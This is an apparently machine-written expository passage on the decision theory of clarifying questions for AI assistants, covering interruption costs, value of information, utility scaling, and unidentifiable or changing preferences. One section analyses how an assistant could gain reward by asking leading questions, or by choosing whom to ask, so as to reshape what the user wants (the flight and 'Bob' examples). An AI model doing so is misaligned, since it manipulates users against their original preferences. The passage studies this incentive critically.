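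Even a few seconds can matter in timing an offer of help. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut used the message's length to set how long it waited before offering help.

### Predicting the cost of an interruption

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, measured interruption costs in money. They asked users how many dollars they would pay to avoid each type of interruption, such as a phone call or an alert on the screen, in each state of attention. The program can't observe the user's state directly, so it averages over the possible states:

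expected cost of interruption = Σ_j Pr(state j | evidence) · cost in state j

Suppose a user would pay $0.10 to avoid an alert when they are easy to interrupt, $1 in an intermediate state and $4 when they are hard to interrupt. If the program gives these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost of an alert is $1.15, of which $0.80 comes from the 20% chance that the user is hard to interrupt. A program that considered only the most likely state would put the cost at $0.10.

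To predict these states, Horvitz and Apacible recorded five hours of office work by each of two people. The participants later watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. A model then predicted their labels from computer activity, calendar entries, sound and head position.

| How the program predicts the current cost level | First participant | Second participant |
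|---|---|---|
| Always predict the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Model trained on the same person | 73% | 64% |
| Model trained on the other participant | 32% | 28% |
| Model trained on three people, including this one | 55% | 66% |

A model trained on a participant's own data clearly did better than always predicting the most common level, but a model trained on the other participant's data did worse than that. So for a new user, an assistant needs either some labelled data from that user or a model trained on many more people.

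The reported accuracy of the personal models is probably too high. Horvitz and Apacible divided the recordings into two-second periods and randomly assigned 85% of them to training. The first participant's state changed only 202 times in 9,384 periods, so most of the test periods had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. A fairer test would use recordings from a different day.

The models also predicted how long it would be until the next low-cost moment. For the first participant, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common waiting time. For the second, they were right 69% of the time, only slightly better than the 65% from always choosing the most common time. An assistant with such a forecast can compare asking now, acting now and asking later. If the booking isn't urgent, it may be best to wait ten minutes and then ask.

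### Telling an agent how busy the user is

A language-model agent usually has no forecast of this kind, but its instructions can include how busy the user is. Pu and colleagues tested whether this information changes how often an agent asks questions. They took tasks that agents could complete, removed important information from the instructions, and ran agents on the shortened tasks to see which omissions led to failure. A language model simulating the user could supply the missing information.

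In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 300 attempts at tasks that required software tools. Different versions of the instructions described the user as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, someone doing other work but available, or a supervisor waiting to answer. When the model could not ask questions, it completed an average of 39.3% of each task's checkpoints.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Checkpoints completed |
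|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent responded to the description in the right direction. Pu and colleagues compare the versions by average improvement per question, which was highest for the executive version and the one without a description. But to decide how often to ask, we need to know how much improvement the additional questions produced.

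Suppose utility equals the share of checkpoints completed. Compared with the executive version, the agent without a description asked 62 more questions and completed 6.6 percentage points more checkpoints. Over 300 attempts, that improvement equals about 20 complete tasks, or 0.32 tasks per additional question. The supervisor version asked another 80 questions and gained 2.3 points, or 0.09 tasks per additional question. Of the four versions, the supervisor version is best when a question costs less than 0.09 tasks. The version without a description is best between 0.09 and 0.32, the executive version is best between 0.32 and 0.40, and above 0.40 the agent should never ask.

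These limits are rough, because a difference of 2.3 points could partly be chance. They also measure only the value of a question and leave out the cost of asking it. The simulated user was never busy and always answered, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't quantify the cost of interaction.

Counting questions can also misstate the burden on the user. On these tool-based tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points in success when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. Another language model reviewed the conversations and found problems with the questions in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. The most common fault was combining several questions in one. A combined question is harder to answer, but it may still be better for a busy user than two interruptions.

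### Why the average over users depends on the scale

Even an exact cost for a question can't be compared with the EVOI unless both are on the same scale. Scale is also a problem within the EVOI, because the assistant calculates it by averaging over different possible users.

A person's preferences don't determine a unique utility function. If u describes them correctly, so does a · u + b, for any positive a and any b. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) gives this as the reason for the custom of setting the best outcome's utility to 1 and the worst's to 0. The choice of a and b doesn't affect decisions for a single user whose utility function is known, but it does affect them when the assistant is unsure which utility function the user has.

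*On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines this problem. Expected expected utility is an average taken twice, first over the possible outcomes of a decision and then over the possible utility functions. In the flight example, the user is price-minded with probability 0.6 and time-minded with probability 0.4. The table shows the effect of multiplying both of the time-minded user's utilities by the same factor.

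| Factor | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Booking without asking | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.44 | A | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | A | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.04 | B | 0.36 |

The time-minded user has the same preferences in all three rows, but doubling the utilities changes the booking from A to B, and halving them makes a question that costs 0.2 no longer worth asking.

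The factor works like a change in probability. Doubling the time-minded user's utilities has the same effect on the booking as lowering the probability of a price-minded user from 60% to about 43% (odds of 0.6 : 0.8 instead of 0.6 : 0.4). An assistant that correctly estimates how common each type of user is can therefore still book the wrong flight if it misjudges the relative scale of their utilities.

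Adding a constant to one type's utilities doesn't change whether the assistant should ask. It shifts the average by the same amount whatever the assistant books and whether or not it asks first, so it cancels out. For this decision, the possible utility functions need a common unit, but their zero points can differ.

Minimax regret has the same problem, even though it doesn't use probabilities. Under that rule, the assistant booked B because A could cause a regret of 0.8 and B only 0.6. If we halve the time-minded user's utilities, A's maximum regret falls to 0.4 and the assistant books A. Expected information gain avoids the problem, but only because it ignores utilities.

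### Choosing a common scale

Boutilier uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when the double average leads to sensible decisions. One sufficient condition, suggested by standard gambles, is that all possible users agree on the best and worst outcomes, and that the difference between these outcomes matters equally for every type of user. We can then set their utilities at 1 and 0 for everyone.

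Each utility is now a chance of getting the shared best outcome instead of the shared worst one, so flight A's average of 0.68 makes it as good as a 68% chance of the best outcome. We can no longer double one type's utilities, because that would move its best outcome away from 1.

It is fairly easy to agree on the best and worst outcomes, such as a free nonstop flight and missing the trip altogether. It is much harder to justify assuming that the difference between them matters equally to every user. Suppose that, relative to the difference between the flights, missing the trip is twice as bad for the time-minded user as we first thought. To keep the whole range between 0 and 1, we would have to shrink the difference between the flights from 0.8 to 0.4, and the value of perfect information would fall to 0.16, as in the first row of the table. A user with more to lose from missing the trip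 would therefore count for less in the choice of flight, although neither flight involves missing it.

Using each user's own best and worst available flights as the endpoints is worse, because it removes the information about stakes that makes EVOI useful. The price-minded user would rate A at 1 and B at 0, and the time-minded user would do the reverse. The value of perfect information would then be 0.4 on every trip, whether the wrong flight meant a lost day or a slightly longer wait.

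Researchers often normalise utilities without defending the comparison this implies. In their 1998 paper on classifying utility functions, Chajewska and colleagues state that two utility functions must have the same zero and scale to be compared, and assume that the functions in their database already do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses two normalisations for the weights a person gives to different criteria, one making the weights add up to 1 and the other making their squares add up to 1. Both preserve each person's ranking of the options, but they would lead to different averages over people. Someone who cares about a single criterion has a weight of 1 under either normalisation, but someone who cares equally about two has weights of 0.5 each under the first and about 0.71 each under the second, and so would count about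 41% more under the second.

Money is a more practical unit. Suppose a price-minded user would pay $60 to avoid being put on flight B, and a time-minded user would pay $80 to avoid flight A. The value of perfect information is then 0.4 × $80 = $32. Horvitz and Apacible's method also gives the cost of an interruption in dollars, so the assistant can subtract that cost from the value of the information. But a dollar matters more to some people than to others. If time-minded users are mostly well-paid business travellers who would pay $160, the assistant books B if it doesn't ask, even though 60% of users prefer A. Some of those users may be price-minded because they have little to spend. An employer that pays for all the trips might accept this result, but a public service probably shouldn't.

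A designer could measure utility by how many short questions the user would answer to avoid the wrong flight. If a price-minded user would answer 12 and a time-minded user 16, and the chance that the user is time-minded is 0.4, perfect information is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 questions. An assistant that can get it with one question should ask. This measure avoids the influence of income, but it assumes that a question bothers both types equally, which is doubtful because time-minded users are by definition short of time.

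None of these units is right for every purpose, but the decision to ask often doesn't depend on the exact scale. If a question costs 0.05 and the answer is always right, the assistant should ask as long as the factor on the time-minded user's utilities is above about 0.16. Asking would still be worthwhile even if the original scale overstated that user's stakes sixfold. If the question costs 0.2, the factor has to be above 0.625, so a much smaller error could change the decision. A designer can run this check before working on a better scale.

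### How people weigh uncertainty against cost

People decide whether to ask each other questions without writing down a utility scale. *Act or Clarify?* tests whether their decisions still follow the logic of expected regret, under which uncertainty matters more when acting on a wrong guess would have worse consequences. Participants played the role of the assistant.

In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one category (such as soft drinks) or ask what the customer wanted. The customer was either equally likely to want each category or almost certain to want one of them. The full list had either four or eight items, and listing eight took more effort.

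With eight items, the odds of asking were about 4.9 times as high under high uncertainty as under low uncertainty (95% interval 2.1 to 12). With four items, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and people who were unsure tended to list everything instead. Expected regret predicts this pattern, because a bartender who can give a low-effort reply that suits every customer loses little by not knowing what this one wants.

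In the second experiment, 118 participants (after exclusions) rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to choose each response to a request for action. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A mistake could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Introducing uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 19.9 points. Going from two options to three raised it by only 0.03, even though a third option raises the chance that a random guess is wrong from one half to two thirds. The rating was 4.5 points higher when mistakes were more serious (95% interval 0.4 to 8.5).

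This experiment gives much weaker evidence that uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake reinforce each other. Some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and by 18.6 when they were trivial. The difference is small, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The results fit nearly as well with a simpler habit of asking whenever the request is unclear, and slightly more often when a mistake would be serious.

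The paper's mathematical model covers only the first experiment. It gives the right category a utility of 1, the wrong category 0 and the full list 1 − δ, where δ is the cost of listing everything. The probability of asking rises with the expected regret (ER) of the best reply:

Pr(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (ER − c)))

Here c is the regret at which a person is equally likely to ask or reply, and τ determines how sharply the probability changes around that point. The fitted values were about 0.18 for c and 3.6 for τ. The cost of listing everything was 0.32 with eight items and 0.11 with four. The fitted chance that the customer wanted the less likely category was 0.49 under high uncertainty and 0.17 under low uncertainty.

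| Situation | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items, high uncertainty | Full list | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight items, low uncertainty | Likelier category | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four items, high uncertainty | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four items, low uncertainty | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |

The figures in the table come from putting the average fitted values into the model's equations. With four items, the full list is the best reply whether uncertainty is high or low, so the model predicts no difference in asking between the two levels.

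The model matched how often people asked (posterior predictive p ≈ 0.48) but not the complete pattern of replies (p ≈ 0.003). One reason is that participants preferred the category mentioned last, which the model doesn't account for. It predicted the data significantly better than a version that ignored the cost of the full list, one that ignored uncertainty, and one that averaged regret over all replies. The comparison didn't include a rule based on information gain or one that subtracts the cost of asking from the EVOI.

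The paper allows the fitted c of 0.18 to be interpreted as the cost people assign to a question, but the experiments didn't test this by varying the cost of asking, for example by making the customer impatient. The number also depends on the assumption that a correct reply is worth 1. If we double all the utilities and c, and halve τ, the model predicts exactly the same probability of asking. Extending the model to the second experiment would require measuring the effort of a long answer and the damage from a broken door on one scale, and the researchers see "no obvious common currency" for the two.

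## When answers cannot settle what the user wants

Boutilier describes preference elicitation as "extracting" information from a user, as if the user already had a complete preference and questions revealed it unchanged. The EVOI calculation likewise assumes that the user has a single utility function, that this function is among the assistant's hypotheses, that answers can tell it apart from the others, and that answering doesn't change it. Even a perfect common scale for utility and cost would not remove these more basic assumptions. Each can fail, and each failure affects the calculation differently.

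### When the right hypothesis is missing

In the flight example, the assistant considers only users who care mainly about price or mainly about travel time. Suppose the actual user cares mainly about comfort, and rates flight A at 0.6 and the cramped nonstop flight B at 0.15. If the assistant asks whether price or travel time matters more, neither answer fits, but this user says "travel time" with probability 0.7 because long journeys are uncomfortable.

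If the assistant doesn't ask, it books A and the user gets a utility of 0.6. If it asks once, the user gets 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.285 on average. The assistant valued the question at 0.252, but asking it lowers this user's expected utility by 0.315, not counting the effort of answering.

Further questions make the assistant more confident but don't correct its mistake. After ten similar questions, with seven answers of "travel time" and three of "price", it puts the probability of a time-minded user at 99.98%. It started with a probability of zero for a comfort-minded user, and under Bayes' rule no answer can raise that. The computed EVOI of another question falls to zero, so the assistant stops asking.

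A designer could add a check on whether any hypothesis predicts the answers well. If users answer correctly 90% of the time, a user who cares most about time would say "travel time" in seven or fewer of ten answers only about 7% of the time. Such a result would be only weak evidence of a poor fit, and ten questions are already far more than a flight booking justifies.

A hypothesis is often missing because the user thinks in terms that the assistant doesn't have. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, discuss users who want a "safe" car. A parent may mean airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean the brakes and roll bars. The seller can't simply add "safe" to the catalogue, because the word means something different to each buyer. Their model therefore gives a car x the utility

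u(x) = r(x) + b · c(x)

Here r(x) is the value of the car's catalogue features, c(x) is 1 if the car meets the user's own definition of safety and 0 otherwise, and b is the bonus for a safe car. The assistant asks questions such as "Do you consider this car safe?" and keeps every definition that fits the answers. It then uses minimax regret, taking the worst case over the remaining definitions.

The assistant needs to learn only as much of the definition as the decision requires. Suppose the best car overall is worth 0.9 without the bonus, the bonus is 0.2, and the best car that could still turn out to be safe is worth 0.65. Even with the bonus, that car reaches only 0.85, so the assistant can recommend the first car without finding out what the user means by "safe".

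The 2009 model treats r and b as known. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (2010), by the same researchers, has the assistant learn them together with the definition, which makes answers harder to interpret. A user may prefer one car to another because of its catalogue features or because only that car counts as safe. An assistant with no concept of safety would attribute the whole preference to something like engine size.

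The program splits the maximum regret into a part due to the unknown utilities and a part due to the unknown definition, and asks about the larger part. In tests with simulated users, 20 yes/no features and about 2,100 available products, the guaranteed limit on regret halved after about 12 questions. The actual regret fell to about 3% of its starting value within ten questions, and the program found the best product after about 35 questions on average. With longer definitions and more features, it took 100 questions to reduce the guaranteed limit to about a sixth of its starting value.

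Every simulated user defined a safe car in the form the program expected, as a list of features it must have or lack, but real users' definitions may not fit that form. *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, a talk on this work (Boutilier, 2009), gives the example of a buyer who accepts either of two types of child restraint. A list of required features can't express "either" unless the catalogue has one feature that covers both. Without one, suppose three cars are identical except that one has the first type of restraint, one has the second, and one has neither. If the buyer calls the first two safe and the third unsafe, no list fits all three answers. The assistant could then at least detect that its hypotheses were wrong, unlike the one that reached 99.98% confidence. For words such as "cute", which no combination of catalogue features defines, Boutilier turns to data from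 other users.

### When several utility functions fit every answer

Even if the right hypothesis is among those considered, the available answers, or the user's own preferences, may not fix a single utility function. What the user wants is then an *underdetermined target*.

Suppose two price-minded users agree on every flight, rating A at 1 and B at 0.4, but one sleeps well on trains and the other can't sleep on them at all. Any given answer to a question about flights is equally likely from either user, so Bayes' rule leaves the users' relative probabilities unchanged after any number of such answers.

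This does no harm while the assistant books only flights. But suppose flight A sells out and a night train becomes available, worth 0.9 to the sound sleeper and 0.1 to the light sleeper. The train's expected utility is 0.5, so the assistant prefers it to flight B, which leaves a light sleeper 0.3 worse off than on flight B. The answer to "Can you sleep on a train?" used to be worth nothing and is now worth 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. An assistant that had kept only one of the two utility functions, because it fitted all the answers, would still put the value of the question at zero. Whether to ask before any train is on offer depends on which trips are likely to follow.

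Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when such ambiguity matters. They study reward functions, which assign a value to each step of a task, and call one *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. Let f(R) be the data that a user with reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result the assistant needs, such as the best booking. The ambiguity is harmless if

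f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. The two sleepers give the same answers about flights and have the same best flight, but they don't have the same best booking once trains are included.

Some of Skalse and colleagues' results concern users who compare possible courses of events. If users make more mistakes when two options are close in value, as in the logistic response model, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step but nothing about steps that can't occur, such as taking the night train when only flights were available. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal less, because they show only the order of the options, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the options are in value. For example, a user who ranks A above B, and B above a missed connection, hasn't told the assistant how much risk of missing the connection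 they would accept to get A. The researchers caution that the advantage of error-prone answers depends heavily on the errors following the assumed pattern.

A change in the odds can leave an assistant unsure which option the user prefers, even if the options stay the same. Suppose the assistant learns only from past bookings, made when passengers on flight A missed their connection 10% of the time. It can learn the average value of taking A from these bookings, say 0.8, but many pairs of values for making and missing the connection have that average.

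| | Connection made | Connection missed | Average, 10% missed | Average, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second user | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

If flight B is worth 0.6 to both users, the second should no longer take flight A in a winter when half the passengers miss the connection, but past bookings don't show this. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's outcome probabilities change, the old data fit reward functions that give the action any average value under the new conditions. The proof covers any data that can be calculated from the long-run values of actions, including the user's observed behaviour, and it requires that rewards may depend on what happens after the action. This is a good argument for asking the user directly how bad it would be to miss the connection, because watching the user can't provide that information.

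### When the response model is also unknown

An assistant can infer what users want from their answers only if it knows how users turn preferences into answers. Suppose a user who is repeatedly asked whether price or time matters more says "price" nine times out of ten. The user might care more about price and answer correctly 90% of the time, or care more about time and answer wrongly 90% of the time.

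In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this for observed behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. In the extreme case, the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

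Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by habit. Another is that the person wants the exact opposite of what we think and reliably fails to get it, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation. The argument is partly informal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that an assistant needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply.

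One such assumption, that people answer clarifying questions correctly more often than not, is easy to accept. It rules out the user who is wrong 90% of the time, but a smaller bias can still mislead the assistant. Suppose 60% of users care more about price and the rest care more about travel time. If 40% of the price-minded users say "travel time" because they don't want to seem stingy, while 90% of the time-minded users answer correctly, then 40% of all users say "price". An assistant that assumes 90% accuracy for everyone would conclude that only 37.5% are price-minded, and more answers of the same kind would make it more confident in that wrong figure.

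### When the user has no complete preference

A user may also be unable to compare the two flights. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory of utility without the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) showed that a set of utility functions can represent such a person's preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy the other standard axioms. The person prefers one lottery to another only if all the functions in the set agree on that ranking.

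Suppose a parent wants to save the family money and also to be home before bedtime, but has no rate for trading one against the other. Judged on price, flight A has a utility of 1 and flight B 0.4, the same as for the price-minded user. Judged on time, A has 0.2 and B has 1, the same as for the time-minded user.

This parent is undecided rather than indifferent between the flights. If flight A's stop were slightly shorter, raising its value by the second standard from 0.2 to 0.25, an indifferent user would choose A, but this parent would still be undecided.

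The assistant's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 no longer have a clear meaning, because neither utility function is the true one. If the assistant insists on an answer, the parent may pick one at random. The assistant would still compute an EVOI of 0.252 and treat the reply as evidence. Compared with booking A at once, following a random reply lowers the expected result by 0.3 under the money standard and raises it by 0.4 under the bedtime standard. EVOI then has a separate value for each utility function, and here the two values have opposite signs.

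A question still has clear value if it helps under every function in the set. If flight A's suitcase fee would make B better by both standards, the assistant has good reason to ask about luggage. Otherwise it can offer "I can't decide" as an answer and, if the user picks it, show both flights. The user's eventual choice settles this booking but is poor evidence of what they will want for the next one.

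Minimax regret also uses a set of utility functions, but it relies on answers to shrink that set. Answers don't shrink the parent's set, because both functions are part of what the parent wants. An assistant that has to ask until maximum regret falls below 0.05 would either keep asking or push the parent into a false choice.

### When the question helps to form the preference

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second bet. An assistant would therefore infer opposite preferences depending on whether it asked these people to choose between the bets or to price them. In later experiments, asking for rankings instead of prices weakened the effect considerably but introduced other distortions.

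Standard gambles have a similar problem, because the questioner must choose the order in which to offer the lotteries. With *titration*, the probability of the good outcome falls in small steps until the answer changes. With *ping-pong*, it alternates between high and low values. In *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and Goldstein (1998) randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of the two. The computer programs used for each procedure were otherwise identical, and described life with severe anaemia or chronic bone pain from Gaucher's disease.

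Titration gave average utilities that were 0.10 to 0.15 higher. The experiment also compared standard gambles with the *time trade-off*, which measures how much lifespan a person would give up for better health. Together, the two choices of method changed the average rating of the same condition by as much as 0.28. The gap between procedures persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks. Lenert and colleagues found no sign that the ratings were converging on one true value, and suggest that elicitation strongly influences utilities and may even create them.

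A gap of this size can change which flight the assistant books. If flight B is worth 0.6 and a user rates A at 0.65 under titration and 0.53 under ping-pong, the assistant books A after titration and B after ping-pong. The response model Pr(r | q, u) can allow for this by treating the two procedures as different queries, but only if the user had a utility function u before the interview. If the interview helped create u, the EVOI formula compares the best decision under the user's preferences after the question with the best decision under their preferences before it. The difference may then come from a better decision, changed preferences, or both.

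### Why an assistant could learn to ask leading questions

This lets an assistant score well without serving the user. Suppose a time-minded user rates the nonstop flight B at 0.8, because it leaves early, and A at 0.2. The assistant can ask a neutral question or a leading one, such as "You wouldn't want to waste money on a nonstop flight, would you?" Suppose the leading question makes this user price-minded, so that they now rate A at 1 and B at 0.4.

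| | Booking | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leading question | A | 0.2 | 1 |

An assistant that maximises the user's satisfaction after the booking will ask the leading question. Asking it raises the assistant's score by 0.2 because the user becomes easier to please, but it leaves the user 0.6 worse off as judged by their original preferences.

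*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this incentive with a Markov decision process in which the assistant's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, an assistant can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the assistant judges each step by Bob's preferences at that moment and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. If it judges every step by Bob's final preferences, converting him is the best policy even when it plans only one step ahead.

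Carroll and colleagues compare this second objective to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate a reply after reading it. The examples show that an assistant can have an incentive to change what users want, but they don't measure how strongly real questions do so. The incentive also depends on how the designer scores the assistant. An assistant trained with CLEAT can't earn a better score by changing what users want, because its simulated users' hidden goals stay fixed. Training on real users' satisfaction would remove this protection.

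An assistant can also steer what it learns by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child deciding between banking, which offers an easy reward of 10, and medicine, which offers 1. The child will accept the first parent's answer as final. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother means choosing the easier goal. An assistant booking a flight for a couple could do the same by consulting only the partner who is happy with the cheap one.

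Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the assistant's choice of actions cannot change, on average, the goal it ends up with. An ordinary question meets this condition. In the flight example, the probability that the user is price-minded is 0.6 before the question, and the average probability after the answer is still 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.143 = 0.6. A leading question that leaves 95% of users price-minded does not meet the condition, because it raises the average from 0.6 to 0.95.

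Passing the test doesn't rule out manipulation. If half the users are price-minded and half are time-minded, a question that switched every user to the other type would leave the average at one half. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, *uninfluenceable*, under which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the assistant's actions can't alter.

### Whether the variation is just noise

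The 1998 experiment found a shift in the average answer that remained on retesting, so independent errors can't explain it. This matters because one could defend the standard calculation by saying that users have true utilities, which different procedures measure with error. That defence works if the errors average out. *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* (Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna, 2001) explains that a simpler method may still be useful for studying a population if it only increases the spread of the answers, but may not be if it also shifts the average.

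The defender can assume that each procedure has a fixed bias and subtract it from the answers. But if titration gives 0.65 and ping-pong 0.53, the true value could be either number or something in between, and the answers don't show which procedure is biased. The designer would have to decide that on other grounds, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue.

The reply that appeals to noise is stronger for questions that stay away from the point of indifference. In the prenatal study by Chajewska and colleagues, a shift of 0.10 to 0.15 wouldn't reverse the answers to the first two questions at their average distances from that point, but it could reverse the answer to the third. Lenert's volunteers were also healthy people imagining an unfamiliar disease, whereas someone who has taken fifty flights probably has firmer views about connections.

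### Keeping a set, or modelling the change

Another reply is to keep every utility function that some reasonable procedure supports. If flight A could be worth anything from 0.53 to 0.65 and B is worth 0.6, booking B causes regret of at most 0.05. A question that costs 0.05 isn't worth asking, even though the assistant can't say which flight is better. If B is worth 0.7 or 0.5, every procedure leads to the same booking. This approach works well when the disagreement is small and the designer knows its range. It also suits incomplete preferences, as long as the assistant doesn't expect answers to reduce the set to one function. It can't supply a hypothesis that nobody thought of, and it gives the assistant no way to judge a question that changes the user.

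The assistant could instead model preference change, with a probability that question q turns utility function u into u′. This makes its predictions more accurate, but the designer still has to choose which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues find faults in all eight of the objectives they compare. Relying on the user's initial preferences removes the reward for the leading question in the table, but over a longer period it can lock in wishes that the user has good reason to revise, or push someone towards an ambition they will dislike once they achieve it.

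Their most cautious proposal requires the assistant's policy to be at least as good as inaction under every preference the user could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The requirement can also block harmless questions. If the assistant would otherwise book A, asking the neutral question in the table leads it to book B, which is 0.6 better than A under the user's original preferences but 0.6 worse under the preferences induced by the leading question. The requirement then blocks the neutral question because of a preference that only a manipulative question would create.

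For a single booking, the user's initial preferences are still a sensible default, since few people have good reason to change their values while buying a ticket. But an assistant that works with someone for years needs a way to let them change their mind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. The assistant can't use expected utility to choose between these requests until someone has decided whether Alice's earlier or later preferences should count.

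### Questions that help the user decide

Some questions are useful because they change what the user thinks. If the assistant says "Flight A lands at 1 a.m. Is that all right?", the user learns a fact and may choose differently without valuing anything differently. The ordinary calculation can count that better choice as part of the benefit of asking. "Is it worth $60 to be home before your daughter goes to bed?" may also change what the user values, because the user may never have weighed those two things. Boutilier listed the lack of any "exploration or construction of preferences" as a drawback of standard queries. He pointed to conversational recommendation systems as one response but noted that their foundations in decision theory were weak.

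Adding a bonus to EVOI for helping the user deliberate would require the assistant to recognise good deliberation. It can't rely on the user's satisfaction with the new preference, since the leading question scores well on that measure. A better test is whether the result stays the same when the question is reworded. A designer could ask half the users whether they would pay $60 to be home by bedtime, and the other half whether they would miss bedtime to save $60. If 70% choose the nonstop flight in the first group and 40% in the second, the wording is forming many of the preferences that the assistant claims to discover.

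The assistant can make the same check with one user when the stakes justify a second question. If the answers agree, it can book the flight. If they don't, Lenert's retests give little reason to expect that repeating the questions will settle the matter. The assistant does better to show the user both flights, with prices and arrival times, and let them choose.

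## When the future tasks are unknown

The question about sleeping on trains was useless for booking flights but became useful once a night train was an option. If the assistant can remember answers, the value of a question depends on decisions the user hasn't yet asked it to make.

### Adding up the later uses

The user bears the cost of a question once, while the benefit returns each time the answer improves a decision. Let n_k be the number of times the assistant expects to face decision scenario k while the answer is still valid, including the present task. Let EVOI_k(q) be the value of the answer in one such scenario. Then

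net value of q = Σ_k n_k · EVOI_k(q) − c(q)

If the assistant expects N tasks in total and a task is of kind k with probability π_k, then n_k = N · π_k. The probabilities π_k are the *task distribution*. The formula assumes that the user's preferences stay the same and that the assistant wouldn't learn the answer another way.

Extending the method from one decision scenario to several is mathematically "straightforward", as Boutilier says. Several scenarios with known probabilities amount to one larger scenario, in which each decision is a plan for what to do in every case, and expected utility is still linear in the user's utilities. But the assistant now needs the probability of each scenario as well as the probabilities of the outcomes within it, and Boutilier doesn't discuss where to get them. He is also optimistic partly because an assistant can ignore any outcome that can't occur in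 the scenario at hand, but it can ignore fewer outcomes when it has to prepare for more scenarios.

Suppose asking about price and travel time has a cost of 0.5, perhaps because the user has to think back over several past trips. If answers are right 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.252 per booking before subtracting that cost. Asking then loses 0.248 over one booking but gains 0.504 − 0.5 = 0.004 over two, so it is worthwhile only if the assistant expects at least two bookings. If each booking leads to another with probability s, the expected total is 1/(1 − s), and the assistant should ask once s reaches about 50%.

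This calculation overstates the benefit if the first booking would reveal the preference anyway. Suppose the user always notices a wrong flight and corrects it at a cost of 0.1, and the assistant remembers the correction. If answers are error-free, asking first saves 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 in total, however many bookings follow. If the assistant forgets corrections, asking and storing the answer saves 0.04 on every booking.

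An assistant that values questions one task at a time can fail to ask a question that would be useful over many tasks. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking loses 0.10 on any single booking, so the assistant never asks, however many flights it books. Yet the benefit would equal the cost of asking after three bookings and exceed it by 0.05 after four.

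Wang and colleagues count only the tasks after the present one and leave the present task to a separate rule for clarifying questions. This split can also prevent a worthwhile question. In the example with two bookings, the answer is worth 0.252 today and 0.252 next time. The combined benefit of 0.504 exceeds the cost of 0.5, but neither rule leads to a question because each weighs only one 0.252 benefit against the full cost.

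### Choosing the topic and the moment

Suppose the assistant can ask only one question, and every future task is either a trip or a meal order. A travel question is worth 0.32 per trip and a diet question 0.20 per meal order. If trips make up a share t of the tasks, the travel question is better when

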